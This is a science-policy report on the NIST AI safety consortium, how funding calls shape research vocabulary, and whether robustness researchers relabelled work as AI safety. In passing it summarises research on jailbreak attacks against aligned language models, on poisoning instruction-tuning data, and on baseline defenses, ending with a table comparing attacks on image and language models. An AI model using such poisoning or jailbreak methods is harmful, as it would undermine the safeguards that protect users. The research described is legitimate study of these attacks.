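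Some universities that were listed as a whole took part through a single institute or school. Rice worked through its Ken Kennedy Institute and Syracuse through an institute in its public affairs school. Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information announced that the school itself was joining. The name listed may reflect who signed the agreement more than how many researchers were involved.

The inaugural list has little overlap with NSF's program for research on safe systems. Of the 15 universities in the first round of SLES projects, only Princeton, Ohio State and South Carolina appear on it. Some universities not on the list also joined, including Illinois, which had two SLES projects.

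### How universities announced it

Many universities used nearly the same announcement. University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* (2024) and George Mason University's *Mason selected for participation in Department of Commerce consortium* (2024) have almost identical headlines, and both describe the consortium as a Commerce Department "initiative to support the development and deployment of trustworthy and safe AI". *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, from Illinois's Grainger College of Engineering, Rice University's *Rice joins federal consortium on AI safety*, and UNC Charlotte's announcement use the same description.

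NIST's own launch announcement has the adjectives in the opposite order, "safe and trustworthy". The universities' announcements resemble one another more than they resemble NIST's, so the universities probably worked from a template that the Commerce Department or NIST supplied. Syracuse University (2024), however, wrote most of its own announcement.

| University | Who took part | Existing work described | Borrowed text |
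|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | One engineering research group | Interdisciplinary computing research, in general terms | Almost everything except a quotation from the group's leader |
| Texas A&M | The Institute of Data Science, with staff from engineering, public health, architecture and other fields | No particular project | A passage on AI's risks and benefits, adapted from NIST's 2023 notice |
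| UNC Charlotte | Not stated | None | Nearly everything |
| Rice | An institute with more than 250 faculty and senior researchers | AI for health, energy and urban resilience | The opening, the description of members and the Commerce Secretary's remarks |
| Syracuse | A policy institute founded in 2019 | Social, economic and environmental effects of AI | Part of the Commerce Secretary's remarks |

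None of the five universities described a specific project on robustness. They applied the AI safety label to broad institutes, some of which did little technical research on safety. Syracuse's institute, for example, studies policy. This is only loosely relabelling, because the announcements don't mention any renamed experiment.

Three other members described their contributions more clearly. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory offered its experience in "assured autonomy", which it described as making sure that autonomous systems work safely even in unpredictable environments. DARPA's 2017 program of the same name had referred to safety from the start, so Johns Hopkins had little to relabel. University at Buffalo's *UB joins federal government-led effort to boost AI safety* (2024) lists two groups, one of them a robotics center that already studied the safety and trustworthiness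 of autonomous machines. The University of Oklahoma (2024) cited its work on trustworthy AI for weather research.

These were reasonable offers, but NIST had said it was particularly interested in the most advanced systems, such as the most capable foundation models. A group that tests storm forecasts may know a lot about distribution shift but have little experience with large language models. NIST accepted many kinds of expertise, so such a group could still join.

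### Membership as a credential

Universities valued the recognition. In *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security*, an Ohio State official called membership an "appointment" that acknowledged the university's expertise. Buffalo's vice president for research said the choice of two of its groups reflected decades of leadership in AI. *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* pointed out that the University of South Dakota was the only member in its state. USC Viterbi (2024), the University of Southern California's engineering school, directed readers to a website about the university's participation.

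Membership could also help universities informally. George Washington University hosted a reception for members before the consortium's first in-person meeting and presented student research there, according to the university's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025). Students at the reception could meet people from companies and agencies who might later offer a job or a research partnership.

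It is less clear that membership helped anyone win a grant. No public award abstract or proposal is known to cite it as a qualification. This is only weak evidence that it didn't help, because proposals are usually confidential and applicants would be more likely to mention membership when describing themselves than in an abstract. But reviewers who knew how NIST chose members would have had little reason to give membership much weight.

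### Did members influence standards?

At the launch, NIST said the consortium would help develop guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking AI-generated content. Its working groups covered much the same subjects. The University of South Dakota, for instance, assigned the computer scientist KC Santosh to groups on risk management, synthetic content, red-teaming, and safety and security.

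Academics had good reason to want this work, because other people often adopt NIST's terms and tests. For example, if a robustness researcher persuades a working group to require that reports of a model's accuracy under attack also state the attacker's budget, people who have never read that researcher's papers may follow the practice for years.

Members expected this kind of influence. The University of Maryland expected to work closely with the federal government on research and testing, according to its *UMD TRAILS Joins Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. Buffalo's engineering dean predicted that its faculty would help set standards "for generations to come". Johns Hopkins APL said its contributions would be instrumental in guiding policy. The universities made these statements around the time they joined, before they had contributed anything, so the statements show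 only what they hoped for.

The consortium's size, at 280 members, also limited what each member could do. Smaller working groups would have made it easier to contribute, but NIST does not appear to have published records of who proposed what.

Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, ten months after the consortium launched. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* says they met to review the year's progress and set research priorities for 2025. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had set much of the consortium's agenda.

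Researchers could also advise NIST without joining, by answering its request for information on red-teaming or by holding a workshop. Carnegie Mellon, which was a member, held a workshop but did not need membership to do so. Members would have gained something extra if they saw drafts earlier or could argue with NIST's staff directly. This may well have happened, but it would have left little public record.

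Universities plausibly gained influence by joining, but the case for this rests mostly on what members could have done. The credential they gained is much easier to document. No standard or test is known to have changed because a robustness researcher belonged to AISIC.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Trump administration began changing the consortium's language in early 2025. NIST sent members a revised agreement in early March and told its scientific partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. After an update on March 14, NIST's public web page on the consortium still described members as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world".

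In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute, which had housed the consortium, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The consortium kept its old name for almost another year, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* points out. It became the NIST AI Consortium on May 29, 2026. The change followed a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges new name scope members*.

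NIST kept much of its original description but changed the goal. In 2023 it wanted techniques and metrics that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the new Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) wanted them to promote "the development and use of AI". By October 20, 2026, the invitation on NIST's website referred to "the development of super intelligence (SI)". Trump prefers this term for AI, so it does not mean that NIST now studies only systems more capable than people.

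The list of expertise also changed. NIST removed seven of the original 17 items: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, cooperation between people and AI, and methods that study technology in its social setting. It added "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities". It kept testing and evaluation, and interpretability, so a researcher who attacks models could still join with the same skills, though one who studies fairness would have more trouble finding a suitable item.

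According to NIST, the consortium's planned work for 2026 includes six task groups. One is to work with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, on weaknesses of language models, including their "susceptibility to attack". Much of that work is adversarial robustness research under a different name. Another is to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies. This may be an academic's best chance to influence a standard through the consortium, because the people who write a first draft choose terms and tests that later committees may keep.

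### The center and the consortium in late 2026

The institute that originally housed the consortium has changed its name again, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the center.

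In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently started reporting informally to a White House office. The AP article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Commerce Department had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worried that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

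These troubles may not extend to the consortium, which now carries NIST's name instead of the center's. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped. NIST was still inviting new members in October. No finished work under the new name appears to be public, so it is unclear how active the task groups are.

Membership is also less useful as a credential than it was in 2024. A university that joined today could not announce, as Buffalo did, that its selection reflected decades of leadership in AI, because the amended agreement limits members to a single approved public statement about the consortium. That statement mentions "innovative and secure" AI but not safety, and it must include a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product or service used. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send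 NIST the draft of any outside article for clearance.

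## What is known about how funding calls change what scientists write and study?

Scientists can adopt a funder's wording within weeks, but they rarely leave their field for a grant. Economists and sociologists who have studied targeted funding mostly find that grant winners move modestly toward the requested topic, and some find that the winners return to their old interests when the money ends. There is less evidence on wording, but some comes from the nanotechnology boom and the rewriting of US medical grants in 2025. Little of this research concerns computer science, so it offers only a baseline for comparison with robustness researchers.

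### Four ways to respond to a call

Suppose a funder asks for research on battery safety, and a chemistry laboratory studies how lithium cells age. The laboratory could relabel its work, describing aging as a safety problem while running the same experiments. It could add a component to please reviewers, such as a fire test with an outside partner. It could propose the project on overheating from among those it had already planned. Or it could change fields, hire a fire engineer and spend the next decade studying why cells ignite.

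A real proposal may combine several of these responses, but each leaves different traces.

| Response | What changes, and when | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Titles, abstracts and introductions, in the next round of proposals | Methods, data, collaborators and the papers cited |
| Adding a component | One experiment, partner or section, during the grant | The laboratory's main line of work |
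| Choosing among planned projects | The order in which projects get done, within a year or two | The laboratory's skills and usual collaborators |
| Changing field | Papers, citations, co-authors and hiring, over several years | Very little, and the new work outlasts the grant |

Following rejected applicants can also help show whether a call changed what scientists study or only how they described it. A laboratory that already wanted to study overheating may do so without the grant, while one that added a fire test for the reviewers probably won't run it. Researchers can check again when the funder next changes its terminology, since laboratories that only relabelled their work should drop the old word but continue the same experiments.

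When a grant leads a laboratory to change fields, the change is easy to miss at first. The laboratory has to recruit people, run experiments and get papers through review, so its first results in the new field may appear two or three years after the award.

### The price of a new direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. Myers used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists often propose their own topics to NIH, but the agency also sets aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for calls on narrow subjects such as childhood brain tumors. Myers measured how closely each scientist's published work matched a call and then looked at who applied. If scientists ignore a call that is far from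 their past work and has a small budget, but apply to an equally distant one with a large budget, the difference in budgets suggests how much money the change requires.

The measure of similarity, which Myers describes in an online appendix, compares two documents term by term:

similarity = sum over all terms of (λ₁ × λ₂) / f

Here λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how prominent a term is in each document, and f is how common it is overall. Other things being equal, sharing a term that occurs in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much as sharing one that occurs in one in 100.

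Moving a scientist by one standard deviation on this scale took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Someone with a one-in-five chance of winning $2 million has expected funding of $400,000, so a fourfold increase would mean the same chance of winning $8 million. Yet one standard deviation is a small move. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is the difference between following that with a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a very similar project, and following it with a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, a project of average similarity.

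*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), written for a general audience, estimates that it would cost roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change their research by 30 percent, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grant types. Yet changes of that size are common in the data, so scientists evidently have reasons to change their research other than a single grant.

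Funding calls mainly attract scientists who already work on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. If borrowing a few words from a call were enough to make laboratories working on dissimilar topics competitive, we would expect many more of them to have applied.

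These prices may not apply to other fields. Individual pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, while a machine-learning group can sometimes change subject by downloading new data. The group still has to learn a new literature, but the change is probably cheaper than it would be for a biomedical lab.

### What happens after the award

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the call's objectives. Both effects faded after four to five years.

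A Swedish study found no such difference between winners and rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, examined records of 21 targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They compared the topics of papers by winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied, subtracting one group's change from another's. For example, if the similarity of applicants' papers to a call rose by 8 points and that of non-applicants' papers by 3, then 3 points would count as a general trend and the other 5 as extra movement by applicants.

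Applicants shifted their research toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants shifted at about the same rate as winners. Writing a proposal may have given applicants new ideas and contacts, or they may already have been moving in that direction. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations. The second would be expected if scientists answer calls with projects they already have in mind. Anyone who studied only the winners would have attributed the shift to the funding, though it also happened without funding.

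Text comparisons have another weakness, which is that a scientist who adopts a call's vocabulary will look closer to it even if the experiments are the same. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, largely avoided this problem by using citations to sort papers into topics. They matched British scientists who had won grants on themes set by the funder with others who had proposed their own topics. The sample included 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. Scientists with themed grants changed their research focus more, which is evidence that they did more than relabel their work. But both groups tended to return toward their original interests when the funding ended.

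How far a grant shifts a scientist's research seems to depend on the program's design. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won energy grants from NSF or the Department of Energy with similar scientists who did not. Winners' research moved closer to the topic of their grants. The effect was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for NSF's general calls. ARPA-E is an Energy Department agency modeled on DARPA that explicitly tries to bring new people into clean energy.

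The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland caused larger or more abrupt changes of topic than other grants did. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that papers crediting a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same scientists' publications as a whole changed much less. Scientists may do one project for the funder alongside their usual work, or credit the grant mainly on papers that fit it. An agency that counts only the papers crediting its grants could therefore overestimate how much it has changed what a laboratory studies.

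Publication records can't show why scientists changed topics, so Grit Laudel, a sociologist of science, interviewed experimental physicists at universities in Australia and Germany for *The art of getting funded* (2006). Their strategies for getting funded differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest, because their funding conditions differed. Adapting to funders affected the content of their research, including its quality, as well as how they raised money. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) classifies the ways scientists can respond, which include changing the content of their research, looking for money elsewhere, using what they have differently and trying to change the funding environment.

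### Nanotechnology, a label that came with money

Many scientists who worked on structures a few billionths of a meter across were content to call their work materials science or chemistry until President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, report that scientists then stressed nanotechnology more in their proposals, and that more research institutes added the word to their names, a trend that had already begun. There were 18 journals devoted to the subject by 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still appearing.

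People also applied the label to older work. The physicists who won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunneling microscope, which can image individual atoms, presented it as a contribution to the study of surfaces. People began citing the prize as a landmark in nanotechnology only later.

Some scientists acknowledged that existing research was being relabelled as nanotechnology. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) reports that the chemist Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to nanotechnology, said colleagues were "dressing" up small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science with the name. An insider's account in Slate (2016) quotes a colleague who called "nanotechnology" "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and reports that some scientists still privately admitted it was a convenient name for what they had been doing for years.

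Such remarks can't show how many scientists changed only their wording, and Rip and Voß did not try to count them. But they describe how the label later began to affect the research itself. After a period of fairly indiscriminate funding, governments wanted practical results. A publicly funded Dutch program that ran from 2003 to 2010 had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15 percent of its budget on research related to nanotechnology's risks. A chemist who had accepted the label for the money could later come under pressure to do different work.

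### Do persuasive words help?

Scientists have reason to think that the wording of a grant application affects its chance of funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in grant applications. According to Sciencenews.dk's *The power of words*, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of such words was associated with 46 percent higher odds of funding. For an applicant with a 20 percent chance, that would mean a chance of about 27 percent.

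Adding ten promotional adjectives per thousand words won't necessarily improve an application's chance of funding. Applications with more promotional language also scored higher for innovativeness, and the resulting papers appeared in more influential journals, according to Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024). People with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically. Promotional words also differ from a funder's technical terms, since a reviewer can more easily check whether a project is about "safety" than whether it is "revolutionary".

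### What military calls ask of academics

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) give the most detailed reading of the calls themselves in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They argue that the Pentagon uses the term "basic research" to draw academics into serving military aims. They began with 46,175 documents from the government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

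They built a searchable database and grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which brought together successive years of the same program. They also sorted passages into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. These tools helped them choose what to read closely. They did not try to measure how common each theme was, and they describe their findings as indicative.

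Widder and colleagues drew much of their evidence from three recurring programs for basic research. In 2024, one of these programs invited "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but required it to relate to "long-term national security needs". In a separate call for basic research, the Army suggested that work on laser sensing could help with "field artillery targeting". Widder and colleagues argue that applicants learn to think about their problems as the Pentagon does because this improves their chances, and that the word "basic" lets them avoid asking what the military will do with the results. Refusing the money is hard for some universities. Carnegie Mellon, for example, got 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon.

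Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring argument that they call "one small problem", in which an agency praises a method, says that it does not yet work under realistic conditions and offers money to fix it. In a 2020 call on adversarial machine learning, for instance, the Pentagon cited the success of self-driving cars and then warned that "minute perturbations" could easily defeat deep learning. Calls in 2017 and 2018 had been much harsher and treated the same weakness as a reason to avoid deep learning. They referred to its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it at all.

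For DARPA, they searched for "AI", got 101 results dated between March 2010 and June 2023, and discussed calls that mentioned uses in battle. In a 2010 call, DARPA wanted a camera that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and alert soldiers. In a 2022 call, it described trust as essential to the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems.

Funders and researchers influence each other, which is why Widder and colleagues call the process "mutual enlistment". New techniques entered the funding calls soon after they became prominent among academics. When the Pentagon revised a 2013 call for social science, it changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time.

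Widder and colleagues studied what agencies asked for in their calls, but not the proposals, awards or resulting papers. They acknowledge that studying contracts would deepen their work. A laboratory could mention artillery in its proposal and then build a sensor it had already planned. Their moral argument would still partly hold in that case, because the Army could use the sensor whatever the inventor's motives, but their claim that calls steer research would not, because the laboratory would have built the same sensor anyway. They also picked DARPA calls that mentioned battle, so their examples can't show how typical such calls were.

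### When the approved words changed

In January 2025 President Trump signed orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, which gave researchers a reason to avoid certain words. A team at Harvard Medical School counted diversity-related words, such as "gender" and "racism", in the abstracts of 17,701 NIH grants awarded in 2024 and 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*, the rate of these words fell from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words between October and November 2024. It fell by 25 percent from January 2024 to June 2025.

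The sharpest drop came before Trump took office, and applicants probably didn't cause it. NIH takes months to review proposals, so scientists would have written most of those it funded that November well before the election. A different mix of grants or later editing of the abstracts might explain some of the drop. The team also compared 1,967 grants with their own earlier versions, which is a better test of relabelling, and again found fewer such words in 2025.

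Some scientists told Reuters that they were censoring themselves to improve their chances of funding, while others said NIH officials had told them to remove words. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes NIH guidance of March 4, 2025, that required the removal of "DEI language" from awards that did not support DEI activities. NIH had decided that those projects could continue without the words. By December it had introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms.

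Economists' papers are a better guide to voluntary changes. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compares the use of 197 flagged terms in American and British research. The decline in their use extended to American papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. In the papers that used the terms most heavily, the full texts changed in the same direction as the abstracts, though most of these estimates are imprecise. Even a clear fall in the full text would not show whether economists had dropped a subject or found other words for it. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports a count of such terms in NSF abstracts. The analyst who did the count welcomed the decline but warned that the ideas might have been "hidden or rebranded".

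Scientists probably changed their wording in 2025 about as fast as they ever do, because they could lose an existing grant for keeping a forbidden word. That is a stronger incentive than the chance of winning a new grant by adopting a fashionable one.

Chatbots also make word counts harder to interpret. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that the use of language models in grant writing rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that applicants soon split into those who relied on AI and those who showed little sign of it. Language models use some words more often than people do, so a change in vocabulary after 2022 may come from the software as well as the funder. To learn whether a 2023 call made "safety" more common in proposals, an analyst would need to compare its applicants with people who used the same software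 to apply for other grants.

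## Did robustness researchers change their wording, their research or both?

Some researchers changed either their wording or their research, and some changed both, but the clearest changes followed the arrival of chatbots rather than a federal call for proposals. In 2023, several researchers who had studied attacks on image classifiers moved to language models, and some began to write about "safety". They funded this work partly with older robustness grants. Many winners of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) awards already used the term "safety", and some robustness researchers still prefer "reliable" or "trustworthy". These findings rest on named cases because nobody appears to have published a yearly count of "AI safety", "red-teaming" or "adversarial robustness" in NSF award abstracts.

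### What a count would have to correct

Such a count would not be hard to make. According to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, anyone can search the agency's awards back to 1989, export up to 3,000 results at once, or download all the awards from a fiscal year. In *From Funding to Findings (FIND)*, Smith, Lu and Fan (2025) linked NSF awards to the resulting papers. An analyst could use their database to check whether a laboratory's papers changed along with its grant descriptions.

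The analyst would first have to exclude SLES awards, since NSF told applicants to begin their titles with that prefix. NSF also often gives each university in a joint project its own award, with the same abstract. Augusta University, for example, lists its share of a project with Nebraska under a title that begins "Collaborative Research: SLES". An analyst who counted each partner separately could count the 11 first-round projects as 18 awards. Suppose 5 abstracts mentioned AI safety one year and 30 did the next. If 18 of the 30 were for SLES awards, the number of other abstracts using the term would have risen only from 5 to 12.

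The closest thing to a count is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*. It sorted abstracts from NSF's computing directorate by purpose, using a random sample of 100 from each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. It estimated that about 6 percent of the directorate's AI money went to "robustness/safety", with no clear trend. The method could detect a large change, since it showed privacy research growing from under 1 percent to 5 or 6 percent over the same years.

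The estimate could easily have missed a modest change. If 60 of a year's 100 abstracts were about AI, a 6 percent share would be three or four grants, and chance alone could produce two in one year and six in the next. The analysts also combined robustness and safety into one category, defined as work on distribution shift, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar circumstances, so a grant could count as safety research even if its abstract never used the word "safety". The estimate is a rough baseline for how much robustness research NSF funded before SLES, but it can't show how researchers described that work.

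SLES was too small to change NSF's overall vocabulary through its awards alone. NSF spent over $800 million on AI in fiscal year 2023 and funded about 500 new AI projects, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. Eleven SLES projects would be about 2 percent of those new projects. Unsuccessful applicants may have reused their safety language in other proposals, but an outsider could not trace this.

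### SLES winners before and after the call

The closest comparison is between the titles of two awards. Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison called her SLES project "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild". An earlier NSF award was titled "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild", so it looks as if Li simply replaced "Human-Centered" with "Safety-Aware".

But the earlier project was already about safety. Its aim was to develop "safe, adaptive, and long-term beneficial learning algorithms", according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023). NSF collects proposals for CAREER grants, which support early-career professors, in July. Li's award was public by July 2023, so she had probably applied by July 2022, seven months before NSF posted the SLES call. The call may have encouraged her to put safety in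 the later project's title, but she did not get the idea from it. Both projects concern models that encounter unfamiliar data in open settings. Li's university web page describes her field as "safe and reliable AI".

Madhur Behl of the University of Virginia had even less to change, since the title of Behl's earlier award already began with "Safe". Control engineers had long written this way. The abstract of a University of California, Irvine, award that began in October 2019, given in CPS-VO's *Decision Procedures for High-Assurance, AI-Controlled, Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls the safety and reliability of AI-controlled systems "still an under-studied problem".

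The project led by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is a more likely case of relabelling. Its SLES abstract on CPS-VO borrows its opening from NSF's call, and the borrowed sentences suit a large language model better than the controllers the project then describes. Vamvoudakis was already working on cyber-physical systems, so the opening probably reflects the call more than any change in the research. The plan may still include work that Vamvoudakis would not otherwise have done.

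Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois used the word "safety" most freely. Adams reports that their 2024 project has three parts, each labelled a kind of safety. "Robust-Confidence Safety" means a language model responds appropriately to unfamiliar situations and rare events, which other researchers would call robustness to distribution shift. "Self-Consistency Safety" means it gives logically consistent answers in similar contexts. "Alignment Safety" means its answers serve the user's objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading information.

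The first name is consistent with relabelling, since the problem is old. But the project also includes more than a reworded introduction. Zhao and Zhang proposed to measure inconsistency and false statements automatically using optimal transport, a way to calculate how far apart two distributions are. They planned to use the results in their existing course, "Trustworthy Machine Learning", so they apparently used "trustworthy" in the classroom and "safety" in the proposal for much the same subject.

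### Robustness researchers without SLES awards

"Trustworthy" was an established label for this work by 2018. That year NSF funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. The center's award abstract on Grantome describes defenses against altered inputs and corrupted training data in terms of security and robustness. It also covers "potential abuses of generative ML models", which many people would now call an AI safety problem.

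Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland began with similar wording. Announcements of Feizi's awards describe the work with words such as "robustness", "reliability" and "trustworthiness". In 2020 NIST gave Feizi $387,000 over two years to develop measures that would connect defenses tested by experiment with defenses backed by proof (UMIACS, *Feizi Funded by NIST to Develop Standard Evaluations of ML Robustness*, 2020). A Navy award covered both attacks and natural changes in weather or lighting (University of Maryland, *Soheil Feizi Receives ONR Young Investigator Award to Advance Reliable AI*). An Army award funded work on attackers who adapt to a system's defenses over time (University of Maryland, *Soheil Feizi Receives Prestigious ARO Early Career Program Award*). With another award, Feizi studied how much poisoned training data a network can tolerate (UMIACS).

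In September 2023 Feizi and colleagues published *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They credited the Navy and Army awards, a NIST award with a 2020 number, and GARD, DARPA's program on adversarial attacks. The research had changed in that the inputs were now requests to a chatbot, but it still aimed to prove that a defense works. The word "safety" appeared with the new subject, although much of the money came from grants that the university had announced in other terms.

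Newer NSF abstracts have no common vocabulary. Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University won an award of up to $599,991, starting in July 2025, to study distribution shift, defenses against several attacks at once, and ways to certify robustness in changing environments. AI Analytics lists the award as *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*, and the abstract, which FindGrants reposts, gives the goal as "robust and trustworthy AI". AI Analytics' *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks* describes a project by Yue Xing of Michigan State University in terms of reliability and trustworthiness. A third award, which OpenGrants lists as *A Full-Stack Science of AI Reliability*, is for work in Philadelphia on why AI systems make simple reasoning mistakes.

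Other researchers adopted the word without an SLES award. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell, who is developing ways to control generative models, promises to advance "artificial intelligence safety", according to AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models*. Chenguang Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz, expects to produce "new machine learning methodologies for AI safety" and will evaluate them in simulations of addiction recovery and mental health support, according to OpenGrants. The term is reasonable for these projects because a chatbot that gives a vulnerable person bad advice can do harm.

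FindGrants' *Taming Networks in the Wild* looks more like relabelling. It describes a CAREER project on learning from network data, such as records of who is connected to whom. The difficulties listed, flawed data and "unforeseen environmental hazards", are familiar in robustness research, but the subtitle uses the phrase "Safety-Centric Network Learning Framework". In the SLES call, funders had asked for methods to monitor "unexpected environmental hazards". The resemblance could be a coincidence, and the project may involve new methods, but the subtitle would still be accurate with "robust" in place of "safety-centric".

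Another award reposted on FindGrants, which runs until 2030, is consistent with a real change of subject. The project keeps robustness as its main theme and starts with a familiar problem, how to adapt a large model to new data without making it less robust. It then turns to language models that must enforce "safety guidelines" when users try to trick them, and to AI agents made of several subsystems. The researchers plan to find an agent's weakest subsystem and set rules for which subsystems can trust which, a problem that doesn't arise with an image classifier because it has no such parts to protect from one another.

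### Who paid for the early work on chatbots

A paper's funding acknowledgement is better evidence of what a grant supported than the grant's abstract, because researchers write the acknowledgement after doing the work. Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland had GARD funding. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which Goldstein and colleagues published in June 2023, describes how someone who can tamper with the examples used to tune a language model can change its behavior. The paper studies an old problem, poisoned training data, in a new kind of model.

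They listed ten sources of support, including GARD, the Navy, the Air Force, NSF and the Department of Homeland Security. One NSF award was for TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI. They also thanked Open Philanthropy under "commercial support", alongside a bank and Amazon. DARPA had designed GARD around images, audio and video and made text optional, so the group could move to language models without waiting for a call for proposals on AI safety.

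Carnegie Mellon researchers relied on even older funding. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson credited the Army, the NSF, and DARPA jointly with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Judging by its number, the DARPA agreement dates from fiscal year 2015, before GARD and Assured Autonomy. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that advised on SLES, provided computing for many of the experiments.

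SLES does not seem to have funded any of these three papers from the summer of 2023. Judging by the award numbers, all the NSF grants in the acknowledgements came from earlier proposals, and NSF did not announce the first SLES winners until that October.

A paper could also have "red-teaming" in its title without a red-teaming grant. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credits DARPA's Machine Common Sense program, several other military sources, and companies including Hyundai. None of the programs it credits has "safety" or "red-teaming" in its name.

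An acknowledgement does not show how much a grant contributed. GARD might have paid a student's salary for a year or covered one trip to a conference, and authors have reason to list every grant that could require an acknowledgement. But these papers show that federal money for robustness supported work now counted as AI safety, and that some of that money reached researchers before the safety program made any awards.

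### What changed in the experiments

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues in Goldstein's group tested how well the three main kinds of defense from image research carried over to chatbots: detecting an attack, cleaning the input, and adversarial training. They found that much of the problem was different for chatbots. The preprint lists no funders, so it is evidence of how the research changed but not of who paid for it.

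| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Size of the change to the image | Amount of computing, because the altered text does not have to look normal |
| What the attacker knows | In the standard test, everything about the model and its defense | In realistic cases, often not the model's parameters or its filters |
| Cost of an attack | Sometimes one calculation | 100,000 to a million times as much |
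| Most promising defense | Adversarial training | Filtering or rewording requests |

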